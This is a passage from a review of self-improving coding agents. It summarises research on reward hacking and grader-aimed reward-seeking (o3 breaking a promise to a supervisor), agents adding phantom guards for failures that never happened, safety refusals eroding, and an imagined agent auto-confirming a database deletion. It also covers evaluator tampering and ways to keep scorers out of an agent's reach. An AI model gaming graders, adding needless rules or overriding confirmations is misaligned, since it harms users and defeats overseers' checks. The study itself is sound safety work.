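With normal reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time on a related set of questions, so the gap could be at most about 16 points. After training it was about 9. The gap is similarly limited for a coding agent that solves most of its tasks, but it can be much larger for one working on problems near the limit of its ability. The failure also doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family, the judge's acceptance rate rose significantly in only three runs.

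### Examiners that share the judge's bias

In the self-play experiment, researchers could detect the problem using the hidden answers. Many qualities of code, such as maintainability, have no answer key, so researchers may use another model for the final evaluation. That model can make the same mistakes as the judge used in training.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out how much this matters. Let b be the amount by which the training judge overrates an agent, and suppose the examiner overrates it by λb, apart from random error. Then, on average,

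measured gain = true gain + λ × (b after training − b before training)

If λ is 0, the examiner's errors are independent of the judge's, and the measured gain is right on average. If λ is 1, the examiner makes the same errors as the judge. A constant bias cancels out, so an examiner that overrates every agent by 20 points still measures gains correctly. But training against a judge tends to increase the bias b.

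In the self-play experiment, the training judge's score rose from 71.6 to 93.8 points, while the true score fell by 0.7, from 20.9 to 20.2. The gap between the two scores, b, therefore grew by 22.9 points, from 50.7 to 73.6. Using the training judge as the examiner would have given a measured gain of 22.2 points, and an examiner with λ = 0.5 would have given about 11.

Zhou had several other models judge the same answers, and the results make it possible to estimate λ for each:

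| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.3 |

The estimates are rough, since they come from one training run. But they suggest that a larger model from the same family is a poor independent check, and that a model from another family is better but still has some of the bias. New test questions don't solve the problem if the same judge grades them. Estimating λ requires a trustworthy reference, such as tests of the property in question, a panel of experts, or a fixed set of labeled examples.

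### Models that aim at the grader

A model may also learn to think about its grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model works out what would earn a high reward and does it. For example, it might consider writing code that recognizes the test inputs, decide that the grader would probably notice, and solve the task properly instead. Such a model is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well as long as it expects the grader to catch cheating.

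Good behavior can't show whether a model is trying to do the task well or to satisfy the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. The study trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The study used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and choose the answer they think the testers want.

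The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points later. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve a grader. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and these versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how often the released o3 would side with the grader.

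Training a model to cheat also made it more sensitive to what the grader rewards. The researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to hack its rewards. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted the ordinary model's behavior by an average of 33 points and the hacking model's by 86. So if a self-improving agent learns to exploit a few bad tests, the damage may extend beyond those tests.

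It is unclear how general the o3 result is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a small course project, but its result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the same effect.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with compute held fixed, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

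Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment has 100 chances to be reinforced. If the attempts are spread over 100 environments, it has only 10. Asking "what will the grader reward?" can help in all 1,000 attempts either way. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. There, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

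If the prediction is right, training self-improving agents on varied tasks poses a dilemma. Variety is the usual protection against learning tricks that work in only one place, and Wei and colleagues recommend varied code for self-play. But variety could also encourage a general interest in pleasing graders, because that interest is useful in every environment. Solving the intended task also works across environments, so variety may do less harm when the graders are accurate and hard to fool.

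### Hiding the tests and the score

Hidden tests are a good defense against code that recognizes particular inputs. A second test that uses the name "bob" followed by a line break would catch the Django cheat. But hidden tests have gaps too, and they have to stay hidden from the improver as well as the agent doing the task. The model that proposed improvements in the Darwin Gödel Machine saw the hidden tests, so its suggestions could reflect them.

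A stricter arrangement also hides the score used to decide which agents to keep. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) divides its tasks into three sets. The agent that writes the edits can request results only from the training set. The search program uses the validation set to choose which agents to build on and which evaluators to keep. The test set stays unused until the search is over.

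With this division, edits can't be tailored directly to the validation tasks, but the search still favors agents that do well on them partly by chance. Scoring the agents on the untouched test set reveals this. Hiding scores also does little to prevent reward-seeking, since a model can guess what a grader rewards without seeing its scores. In the o3 experiment, the models acted on beliefs about a grader whose scores they never saw.

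### Evaluators the agent cannot edit

An agent that can rewrite its own program could also rewrite the code that scores it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine ("Red Queen") lets the agent edit nearly everything, including the instructions and code of the model judges, but keeps the scoring program outside the editable files. This blocks the most direct kind of reward hacking, and there seems to be little reason to omit this safeguard.

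Protecting the evaluator from tampering doesn't stop an agent from producing work that fools it, so the evaluator also has to be good at judging that work. In Zhou's main experiment, the model could influence the reward only through its answers, yet the judge's acceptance rate ended up 74 points above the true accuracy.

### Making the judge solve the problem first

Using more judges or larger ones helped little. Zhou tried a panel of three judges from different model families and accepted an answer only if all three did. After self-play, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favorable of three runs. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, training raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. A separate judge not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often. All the judges responded to how plausible an answer looked, so training could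 produce wrong answers that they all accepted.

A judge prompted to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2%. If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the one it is judging, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7%.

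This method needs a judge that can solve the problem. In the experiment with 16 programs, it reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The gap grew because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. Code is also harder to compare than a number, since two correct programs can look very different. For coding agents, a better version might have the judge write tests from the bug report before it reads the patch.

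An accurate judge is also not enough by itself to make an agent better. Zhou used a judge that solved each math problem without seeing the model's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during self-play, so the reward no longer taught the model to be convincing, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

### Evaluators that improve with the agent

A fixed evaluator can become less useful as the agent improves. A reviewer that recognizes only crude mistakes can't help choose between two good patches. Red Queen therefore improves its evaluators during the search. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology, in which each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The method extends Huxley's search and works in stages:

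1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole stage and grades every agent's work, so the grades are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of the evaluator and tests them on examples with known answers. For code review, these are patches with recorded decisions to accept or reject them.
3. At the end of the stage, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it has done better on these examples. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which is lower when there are few results.
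4. The program erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, then regrades saved work as needed.

The known answers prevent the evaluator from drifting toward whatever the agent produces. If every candidate's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy, the chosen evaluator can be at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. For example, if the estimates are within three percentage points, one replacement could lose up to six points of accuracy, and a series of replacements could lose more. The bound applies only to the kinds of work that the known examples cover.

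Iacob and colleagues tested Red Queen on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The coder's reward combined the benchmark's executable tests with grades from the evolving reviewer. The final agent passed 82.1% of the unseen tasks. A similar search without the evolving reviewer reached 75.0%, and the model in a standard harness reached 68.8%. On Polyglot the advantage was smaller (71.7% against 69.9%), but Red Queen also used fewer tokens.

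This is good evidence that a learned reviewer can add something to tests, but the reviewer's grades may not explain all of the gain. The coder and reviewer share much of their code, and 83% of the accepted edits in the DeepSWE search changed shared parts, so some edits made while improving the reviewer could have helped the coder directly. Tests also remained part of the coder's score throughout, so the result doesn't show that an evolving judge could replace them.

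In the experiments on scientific papers, which lacked such an anchor, an AI reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, Red Queen collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions, somewhat fewer than the more lenient reviewer did. This remedy assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer could earn the reward by learning to recognize AI-written text instead of bad research.

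The panel's four reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the best evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for the writer from the comparison search. But all four were AI systems, including one from the Red Queen search itself, and no human reviewers read the papers. If the four share the biases of the reviewers that guided the writer, λ is above zero and part of the gain may not be real. The strictest of the four accepted 5% of the evolved writer's papers and 1% of the other writer's.

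## Forgetting, harmful lessons and lost safeguards

An update that raises an agent's score can also make it worse at things it used to do well. Training on new tasks can overwrite weights that the agent relied on for old tasks. As a collection of skills grows, the agent has more trouble picking the right one, and a new rule in the harness can conflict with an older rule. The agent can also lose habits that coding tests don't check, such as refusing to write malware.

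### Counting losses as well as gains

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks before an update and 63 after it. The average shows a gain of three points. A task-by-task comparison might show that the agent solved 12 tasks it used to fail and failed 9 it used to solve. *The Regression Tax* (2026) calls these losses regressions:

change in pass rate = (gains − regressions) / number of tasks

Twelve gains and nine regressions change the average by (12 − 9)/100, or three points. An update with three gains and no regressions would produce the same average, and most users would prefer it.

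This update fixed 12 of 40 failures (30%) and broke 9 of 60 successes (15%). At the same rates, a stronger agent that already solved 90 of the tasks would gain 3 and lose 13 or 14. The update would break more tasks than it fixed for any agent that already solved more than two-thirds of them. Real rates would vary, but a stronger agent has more successes to break and fewer failures to fix.

Some of the changes happen by chance. If there are 20 tasks that an agent solves half the time, two runs of the same agent will show, on average, five gains and five regressions. Running the old agent twice therefore gives a baseline for both counts.

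When an agent learns in stages, researchers record R(t, i), its score on task group i after stage t. Here is an invented example:

| | Django tasks | xarray tasks | C++ tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from Django | 60% | | |
| After learning from xarray | 54% | 50% | |
| After learning from C++ | 48% | 52% | 40% |

Backward transfer is the average change in the agent's score on the earlier groups, from the stage when it learned each group to the last stage. Here it is [(48 − 60) + (52 − 50)]/2, or −5 points. Forward transfer measures how much earlier learning helps with new groups. Both measures require keeping the old tasks and paying to run them again.

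### Overwriting in the weights

Each weight in a model contributes to many behaviors. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current data. That loss doesn't measure abilities that the data don't exercise, so training can weaken them. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting.

How much a model forgets depends partly on how it learns. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved much more of a model's earlier ability than imitation did, for similar performance on a new task. Models forgot more when training moved their outputs on the new task further from what they originally wrote.

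Reinforcement learning can change a model less than imitating an expert does. Suppose a bug has two correct fixes, and the model writes the first 30% of the time, writes the second 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Nearly all its passing attempts use the first fix, so reinforcement learning mostly makes a fairly common answer more common. Training the model to imitate an expert who always writes the second fix would take a larger change, because a very rare answer would have to become the usual one.

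Self-distillation is meant to get the same advantage from an expert's examples. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, January 2026) describes one version. As in OPD-Evolver, one copy of the model learns from another that has extra information, here a demonstration in its prompt. The copy being trained writes its own answers instead of imitating the expert's. Models trained this way forgot less than models trained by ordinary imitation, and a single model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones.

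Repeated self-training can make a model forget what it learned earlier. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues introduced SEAL, which trains a model to write its own training material, called self-edits. Given a passage, the model might write out the passage's implications and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded self-edits that led to better answers afterward. Accuracy on questions about a passage the model could no longer see reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages declined. The reward measured only how well each edit taught the current passage, so it did not favor edits that preserved what the model had learned from the others.

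### Replay and small added modules

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old tasks into the new training data. CoEvo-RSI does a little of this when it reuses good trajectories from earlier rounds. Replay takes up part of each training run and protects only what the old tasks cover. Replaying past bug repairs won't preserve a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Old examples can also be out of date. If xarray reversed its default for metadata, replaying last year's repairs would teach the model the old default again.

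Another approach freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow dimension is 16, W contains 16.8 million numbers while B and A together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. Deleting the addition restores the original model exactly, which makes this kind of training unusually easy to undo.

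The added module can still change any behavior while it is in use. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that training such a module preserved more of a model's other abilities than ordinary training did, but the model also learned less about programming and mathematics. SEAL trained its model through such modules, and successive edits still interfered with each other. Keeping a separate module for each kind of task would avoid this interference, but the agent would have to choose the right module, much as it has to retrieve the right note.

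### More skills, worse choices

Stored skills don't overwrite each other the way weight updates do. But an agent can keep every skill it has written and still get worse, because it has to find and apply the right one.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) classified 92 of 98 software engineering skills as having no detectable effect, four as helpful and two as harmful. Access to skills raised the share of requirements that agents met from 76.59% to 76.93%. Filling a library with ineffective skills gains little, and each one added gives the agent another chance to choose the wrong skill.

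Giving an agent too many skills at once can greatly reduce its success rate. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents looking up economic data completed 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills and only 11.4% with all 50 skills in their input. Retrieving five skills per task brought the rate back to 28.3%. Compared with using no skills, this raised success from 44.0% to 48.0% on the 150 tasks closely related to one of the skills, but lowered it from 16.7% to about 14% on the rest.

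*More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) separated two ways a larger skill library could make an agent worse. The harm from choosing the wrong skill grew with the size of the library, while the effect of the longer input was too small to distinguish from zero. Better retrieval should therefore help more than shortening the skills.

An agent's library of lessons can sometimes grow without harming performance. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that even an unmanaged library improved performance by an average of 2.1% on machine learning and GPU programming tasks. Those agents were repeatedly refining their work, so their earlier lessons were probably relevant to what they did next. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), by contrast, an agent scored 59.3% with a fixed library, 36.3% when the library grew without filtering, and 60.3% when both automatic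 checks and a teacher model filtered the additions. Filtering raised the score of the growing library by 24 points, but this was only one point better than keeping the library fixed.

Deleting skills with low average benefit can also remove useful ones. A skill that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others has an average effect of zero, the same as a skill that does nothing. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) therefore splits such skills into versions that apply under narrower conditions before it deletes anything.

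### Skills compared with plain experience

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing skills is better than simply remembering what happened. Agents worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task they received feedback and could write or revise skills. Keeping this experience raised the score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, compared with starting fresh on each task.

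In three of the fields, the researchers then let two of the models keep their history and feedback but not write any skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents that started fresh averaged 0.469, those with history alone 0.585, and those with history and skills 0.582. The skills added nothing on average. They tended to help when an answer had to match exactly and to hurt on open-ended questions, where an old procedure could be too rigid.

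GPT-4o also accumulated more skills than the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o saved narrow lessons from single tasks instead of combining them into general procedures. They measured whether experience helped with later tasks, but did not retest the earlier ones for forgetting.

### Forgetting by rewriting

A skill can lose useful content when a model tries to improve it. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) had a model rewrite expert skills for 30 rounds without feedback about whether they worked. The model also wrote ten skills of its own for comparison. Over the rounds, the expert skills became more like the model's own, and agents using the rewritten skills did worse. Three independent sequences of rewrites changed the skills in nearly the same way.

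The most damaging losses were pieces of advice that appeared in none of the model's ten versions. Restoring these recovered more performance than restoring other material. The lines most likely to disappear are the ones the model can't supply for itself. For example, an expert's note about an obscure default in xarray is more valuable to an agent than a reminder to run the tests, but a model that tidies the advice may keep only the reminder.

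### Mistakes that spread to other lessons

Suppose an early skill tells an agent to ignore a certain failing test because it is unreliable. With this skill in its prompt, the agent later writes a second skill for releasing software, which includes the step "rerun the tests until they pass". Deleting the first skill leaves the second in place.

*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on Terminal-Bench 2. The agent wrote new skills over five rounds and added all of them to its prompt. Its success rate peaked in the third round, and by the fifth it was only two points higher than in the first. The researchers removed the skills they had identified as the cause of the decline, but this recovered only 17% of the loss.

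Shang and colleagues call the damage irreversible, but their argument is about deleting individual skills, which may leave the same mistakes in later skills. Restoring the whole library from the third round would remove the bad skills and everything the agent wrote under their influence, but it would also remove any good skills written since. A more precise repair would need a record of which skills were in the prompt when the agent wrote each new one, which existing libraries don't keep.

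Their remedy is to check skills before the agent can use them. A program checks the format, an agent tries 14 reserved tasks with and without the skill, and a model looks for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. Because skills that are harmless separately can conflict when used together, the system then adds the surviving skills one at a time and keeps each only if the group's score improves. With these checks, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72%, ten percentage points above the best round without them, and the skill library was about a fifth of the size.

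With only 14 tasks, each task is worth seven points in a single run, so the trial can detect a disastrous skill but not a slightly harmful one. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) shows that small trials reveal little about closer choices. Methods that used execution results to choose between two skills picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. A gate like this probably helps mostly by rejecting skills that are clearly broken or contradict other skills.

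### When the harness grows

Rules in a harness can conflict in the same way. Suppose one rule tells the agent to run every test before submitting a patch, and another ends each job after ten minutes. Each is reasonable alone, but together they stop the agent from submitting a patch to any project whose tests take longer than ten minutes. Testing the second rule only on small projects would not reveal the conflict. Even ELITE, with its validity checks, accepted updates that lowered the agent's score.

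*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect with 802 tasks, including office and business workflows. The researchers, not the agent, expanded the harness by adding tools, skills or specialist agents in stages, and they retested the earlier tasks after each stage. Everything an old task needed remained available, and the model's weights never changed, so any loss came from the additions.

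In relative terms, performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, by 13.8% with skills, and by 46.4% with specialist agents. The last drop looks large partly because the agents solved few of the multi-agent tasks to begin with. With the full pool, OpenAI's Codex passed 8.8% of them in one collection and 4.2% in the other.

Extra tools can give an agent more ways to make mistakes, but they can also help by giving it another way to do a job. In the larger collection of tool-use tasks, an agent passed 26.0% of tasks when it had only the tools each one required and 30.2% when it had the whole catalogue, though it used nearly three times as many tokens with the whole catalogue.

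Ke and colleagues also let agents learn between stages. On the same tool-use tasks, the memory system ReasoningBank raised the pass rate from 30.2% to 36.9%, but on the smaller collection most methods did no better than an agent that learned nothing. One method that rewrites the agent's instructions and another that edits the harness code improved performance on earlier tasks but reduced it on new ones, by 28.5% and 11.1% in the smaller collection.

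### Rules against failures that never happened

Some harmful lessons have no basis. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to improve the harness of an agent playing a simple board game. The models read records of past games and could switch on several guards, including one against a "special-rule violation". In the most important test, every move was legal and marked as legal, so the right response was to change nothing.

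In some of these games, a piece happened to return to the same square, which broke no rule. The models turned on the unnecessary guard in 15 of 60 runs, often explaining that repeated moves probably violated a special rule. They never turned it on when the records lacked repeated squares, and other patterns, such as a run of moves in one column, had no such effect. The models seem to have applied a rule from familiar board games, where repetition matters.

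The result depends heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases. The instructions had described the games as failures, and removing that description reduced the count to zero. Adding a sentence stating that the list of rules was complete also reduced it to zero.

Each of those 15 runs made a single proposal. To see whether such guards would last, the researchers ran a four-round loop that accepted any change that didn't lower the score and never removed an accepted change. The phantom guard was in 1 of 60 harnesses after the first round and 11 of 60 after the fourth, even though the instructions for this loop did not assume there had been failures. The guard did nothing in legal games, so adding it did not lower the score.

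A stricter rule, which accepted only changes that raised the score, still admitted the phantom guard twice because it arrived in the same batch as useful fixes. When the model had to cite a real failure that a guard would prevent, none of the 60 harnesses acquired the phantom guard, and all of them acquired the guards they needed. A coding agent's harness could apply the same test by rerunning the failed job cited to justify each new rule.

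### Memories that the agent rates too highly

An agent that grades its own past work can come to rely on its mistakes. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that store each attempt with a score from a model. The score may influence which memories the agent retrieves and how much it relies on them.

Suppose the chance of retrieving a memory is proportional to

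e^(Q/T)

where Q is its stored score and T controls how strongly retrieval favors high scores. A memory bank holds 80 correct solutions with a score of 1 and 20 wrong ones with a score of 0. If T is 0.5, the wrong solutions make up about 3% of what the agent retrieves. If the model had mistakenly scored them at 0.8, they would make up 14%. Each copied mistake can then enter the bank as a new memory with another high score.

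Retrieving memories by similarity alone doesn't remove the problem if the agent still sees the scores. It will retrieve the same wrong solution, with a score that makes it more likely to trust that solution.

The researchers tested an agent that turns plain-language questions into database queries. It answered 52.4% of questions correctly without memory, 54.0% with memories it had graded itself, and 56.9% after suspicious grades were lowered without using the correct answers. The uncorrected memory still helped a little, so inflated grades had removed only part of its benefit.

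A correction, like the examiners in the previous section, works only if its errors are independent of the agent's. A stronger model often overrated the same memories the agent did. Running the code or looking up a fact gives more independent evidence. Errors that always favor the same kind of wrong answer build up, but random errors tend to average out, which may explain why ReasoningBank could tolerate a judge that was wrong a quarter of the time.

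### Safeguards that wear away

Coding tests don't measure whether an agent would refuse a harmful request, so a loop that selects for passing tests does nothing to preserve refusals. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave an early demonstration. A coding agent worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and summarized its strategies as notes. The researchers then asked it to write malicious code, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

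This could happen even if none of the strategies were malicious, because advice on how to finish a coding job may push a model toward finishing whatever job it receives. The before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of the particular lessons from the effect of putting any long text about coding in the prompt.

Training had similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents its own programming exercises, and found that all of them had become less safe. Safety declined gradually in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps. Absolute Zero uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, the method that caused less forgetting in *RL's Razor*, so reducing forgetting is evidently not enough to preserve safety. But some of these models had received little safety training beforehand, so they only partly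 represent commercial assistants. Another agent, trained to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites and carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) looked for safety failures caused by an agent's own updates, without an attacker. The agents were personal assistants with access to invented emails, calendars, finances and health records. They first did ordinary tasks and could revise their instructions, memory or tools as they worked. The researchers then froze these changes and gave each agent new tasks that it could complete safely. A matching agent that had never updated itself did the same tasks.

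The updated agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the agents without updates. However, the updated agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the others had no unsafe results. This difference exaggerates the risk because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the updated agent behaved unsafely and the other did not.

The results for all the tasks tried during the search are more informative. The updated agents failed on 1,105 of 3,435 tasks (32%), and the agents without updates failed on 833 (24%). Updates made 514 safe cases unsafe and 242 unsafe cases safe, so the same kind of update can add a safeguard in one place and remove it in another. These figures still come from a search aimed at finding failures, so they aren't estimates for everyday use.

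Tools and skills failed most often, in 56% of their tests, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to, although hiding them by default would have been safer. Other agents turned a request about one task into an instruction for all future tasks.

A coding agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an installation hangs because it needs someone to type "yes". The agent saves a rule to answer "yes" to all confirmation prompts. The rule works for months, but then a command requires confirmation before deleting the production database, and the agent answers "yes".

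A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch some of these failures. For one of the models, Das and colleagues built a monitor that stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by instructions or memory but only 55% of those caused by tools and skills. If the defect is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning for using that tool can look harmless.

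### Undoing an update

Version control can keep every past version of an agent's notes, skills and control code. If a rule causes problems, a developer can inspect the change that introduced it and restore the earlier version of the file. A developer can also restore a copy of the model saved before training, but that discards everything the model learned afterward.

A saved version of an agent must include everything that could have caused a change in its behavior. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) describes a skill that one model had developed for answering questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 62.0 to 13.6 when it used the skill, because the skill led it to put a worksheet where the answer should have been. The skill itself hadn't changed, so restoring an earlier copy would not have helped. The developer needs to know which model, harness and skills worked together.

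Rollback can be automatic. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to the 1990s and Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which undoes self-modifications that aren't followed by faster progress. Suppose an agent has solved five tasks an hour over its lifetime, six an hour since change A, and five and a half since the later change B. The algorithm undoes B because progress has been slower since B than since A. But B may not have caused the slowdown, since the tasks may have become harder. The algorithm would also keep a change that leaks private data without slowing the agent down.

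Regression tests, which rerun old tasks after every change, can find problems before users do, but only if they test the right things. According to *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), comparing a skill's output word for word with a saved copy is too strict about surface form. Basing tests on the latest edit doesn't work well either, because the edit is a poor guide to what it might have broken elsewhere. Tests that examine only the final result can miss a necessary step that the agent has stopped taking. For example, an agent might skip a security scan and still produce a patch that passes.

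Human approval can catch changes that no test covers. A careful reviewer would probably question a tool that reveals private details by default. But many harmful rules look sensible in isolation. "Answer yes to all confirmation prompts" fixes an installation, and nothing in the patch shows that the same rule will later lead the agent to delete a database. A phantom guard comes with a plausible explanation, so the reviewer has to check whether the failure it guards against really happened. Reviewers can't learn anything useful from reading a change to the weights, so they have to trust the tests.

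Restoring an agent also can't restore a deleted database or recall a leaked message. Rules about such actions, like the scoring program, are therefore safer outside the files the agent can edit. If the database itself requires a person's approval before deletion, the agent can't delete the data without it, even if it has learned to answer "yes" to every prompt.

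## Cost, and comparison with simply trying more often

A self-improvement loop runs the agent many times before the improved version is ready to use. The original agent could instead use the same compute for extra attempts at the tasks themselves. An improved agent should therefore be compared with the original agent at equal total compute, including the compute used by the loop, and not with a single attempt.

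Extra attempts can help a lot. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The gain over a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because the agent can't solve some tasks however often it tries. A correct patch among five is useful only if there is a way to identify it.

### Five rounds on Terminal-Bench

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Every method started from the same harness, which gave the model a command line and nothing else, and could attempt each task five times:

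- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts.
- Sequential refinement makes one attempt after another, and the agent reads a summary of the last attempt before starting the next.
- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, edits one shared harness in light of the results, and repeats.
- Harness scaling also edits the harness between attempts, but keeps a separate harness for each task.

In one experiment, the methods could use the benchmark's own tests, both to learn from failures and to choose a final answer. These are the averages over the three models:

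| Method | Reported main score | Solved in at least one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 67.6% | |
| Parallel sampling | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Comparing parallel sampling's 82.0% with harness evolution's 69.7% understates how well harness evolution did, because the two scores are measured differently. The 82.0% counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed, and by that measure harness evolution scored 79.0%. The 69.7% is the best evolved harness's score with one attempt per task, which is better evidence of whether the harness improved. It was two points above the starting score, on the same tasks that had guided the edits.

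The comparison also slightly favored the two methods that edit harnesses, because Wang and colleagues did not count the cost of making the edits. With Claude Opus 4.6 and the budget doubled to ten attempts, harness scaling took a small lead, solving 94.4% of tasks at least once, compared with 93.1% for sequential refinement. Harness evolution still came last, at 86.5%.

Simple repetition has also done well in program search, where a checker can score every candidate. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested several methods for improving known results on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. One baseline asked a model for programs, then showed it a random selection of those that ran and asked for more. This baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a much more elaborate search system, on six of the nine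 problems.

### Choosing an answer without the tests

People who use a coding agent rarely have a test that settles whether its work is right. In SWE-bench, the hidden tests for a bug come from the developers' fix, so they don't exist when someone reports the bug. An agent with five candidate patches for Django's validators could not have used those tests to choose one. It could write its own tests, but those may contain the same mistake as the patches. Some jobs, such as making a program faster without changing its output, do come with a reliable check, and for those the 82.0% is a fair guide to what extra attempts can do.

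Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without the tests, so the model had to judge its own attempts. Parallel sampling raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, a gain of 4 points, compared with 14 when the tests were available. Harness scaling reached 71.8%, sequential refinement 69.3%, and harness evolution 67.4%, slightly below the starting score. With harness evolution, GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. These results favor repeated attempts over a shared evolved harness, but not clearly over a harness adapted to each task, because the half-point difference between parallel sampling and harness scaling is less than one task.

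An agent can choose among several answers by majority vote if the answers are numbers, but code patches usually differ too much for this to work. Gideoni and colleagues found that a majority vote among five or ten answers beat every automatically designed harness they tested on the AIME mathematics competition.

Harness evolution needs the tests only while it is developing the harness, an advantage that these scores don't capture. Afterwards the agent can use that harness on tasks without tests, with one attempt at each, whereas parallel sampling takes five attempts at every future task. But this matters only if the improvement carries over to new tasks.

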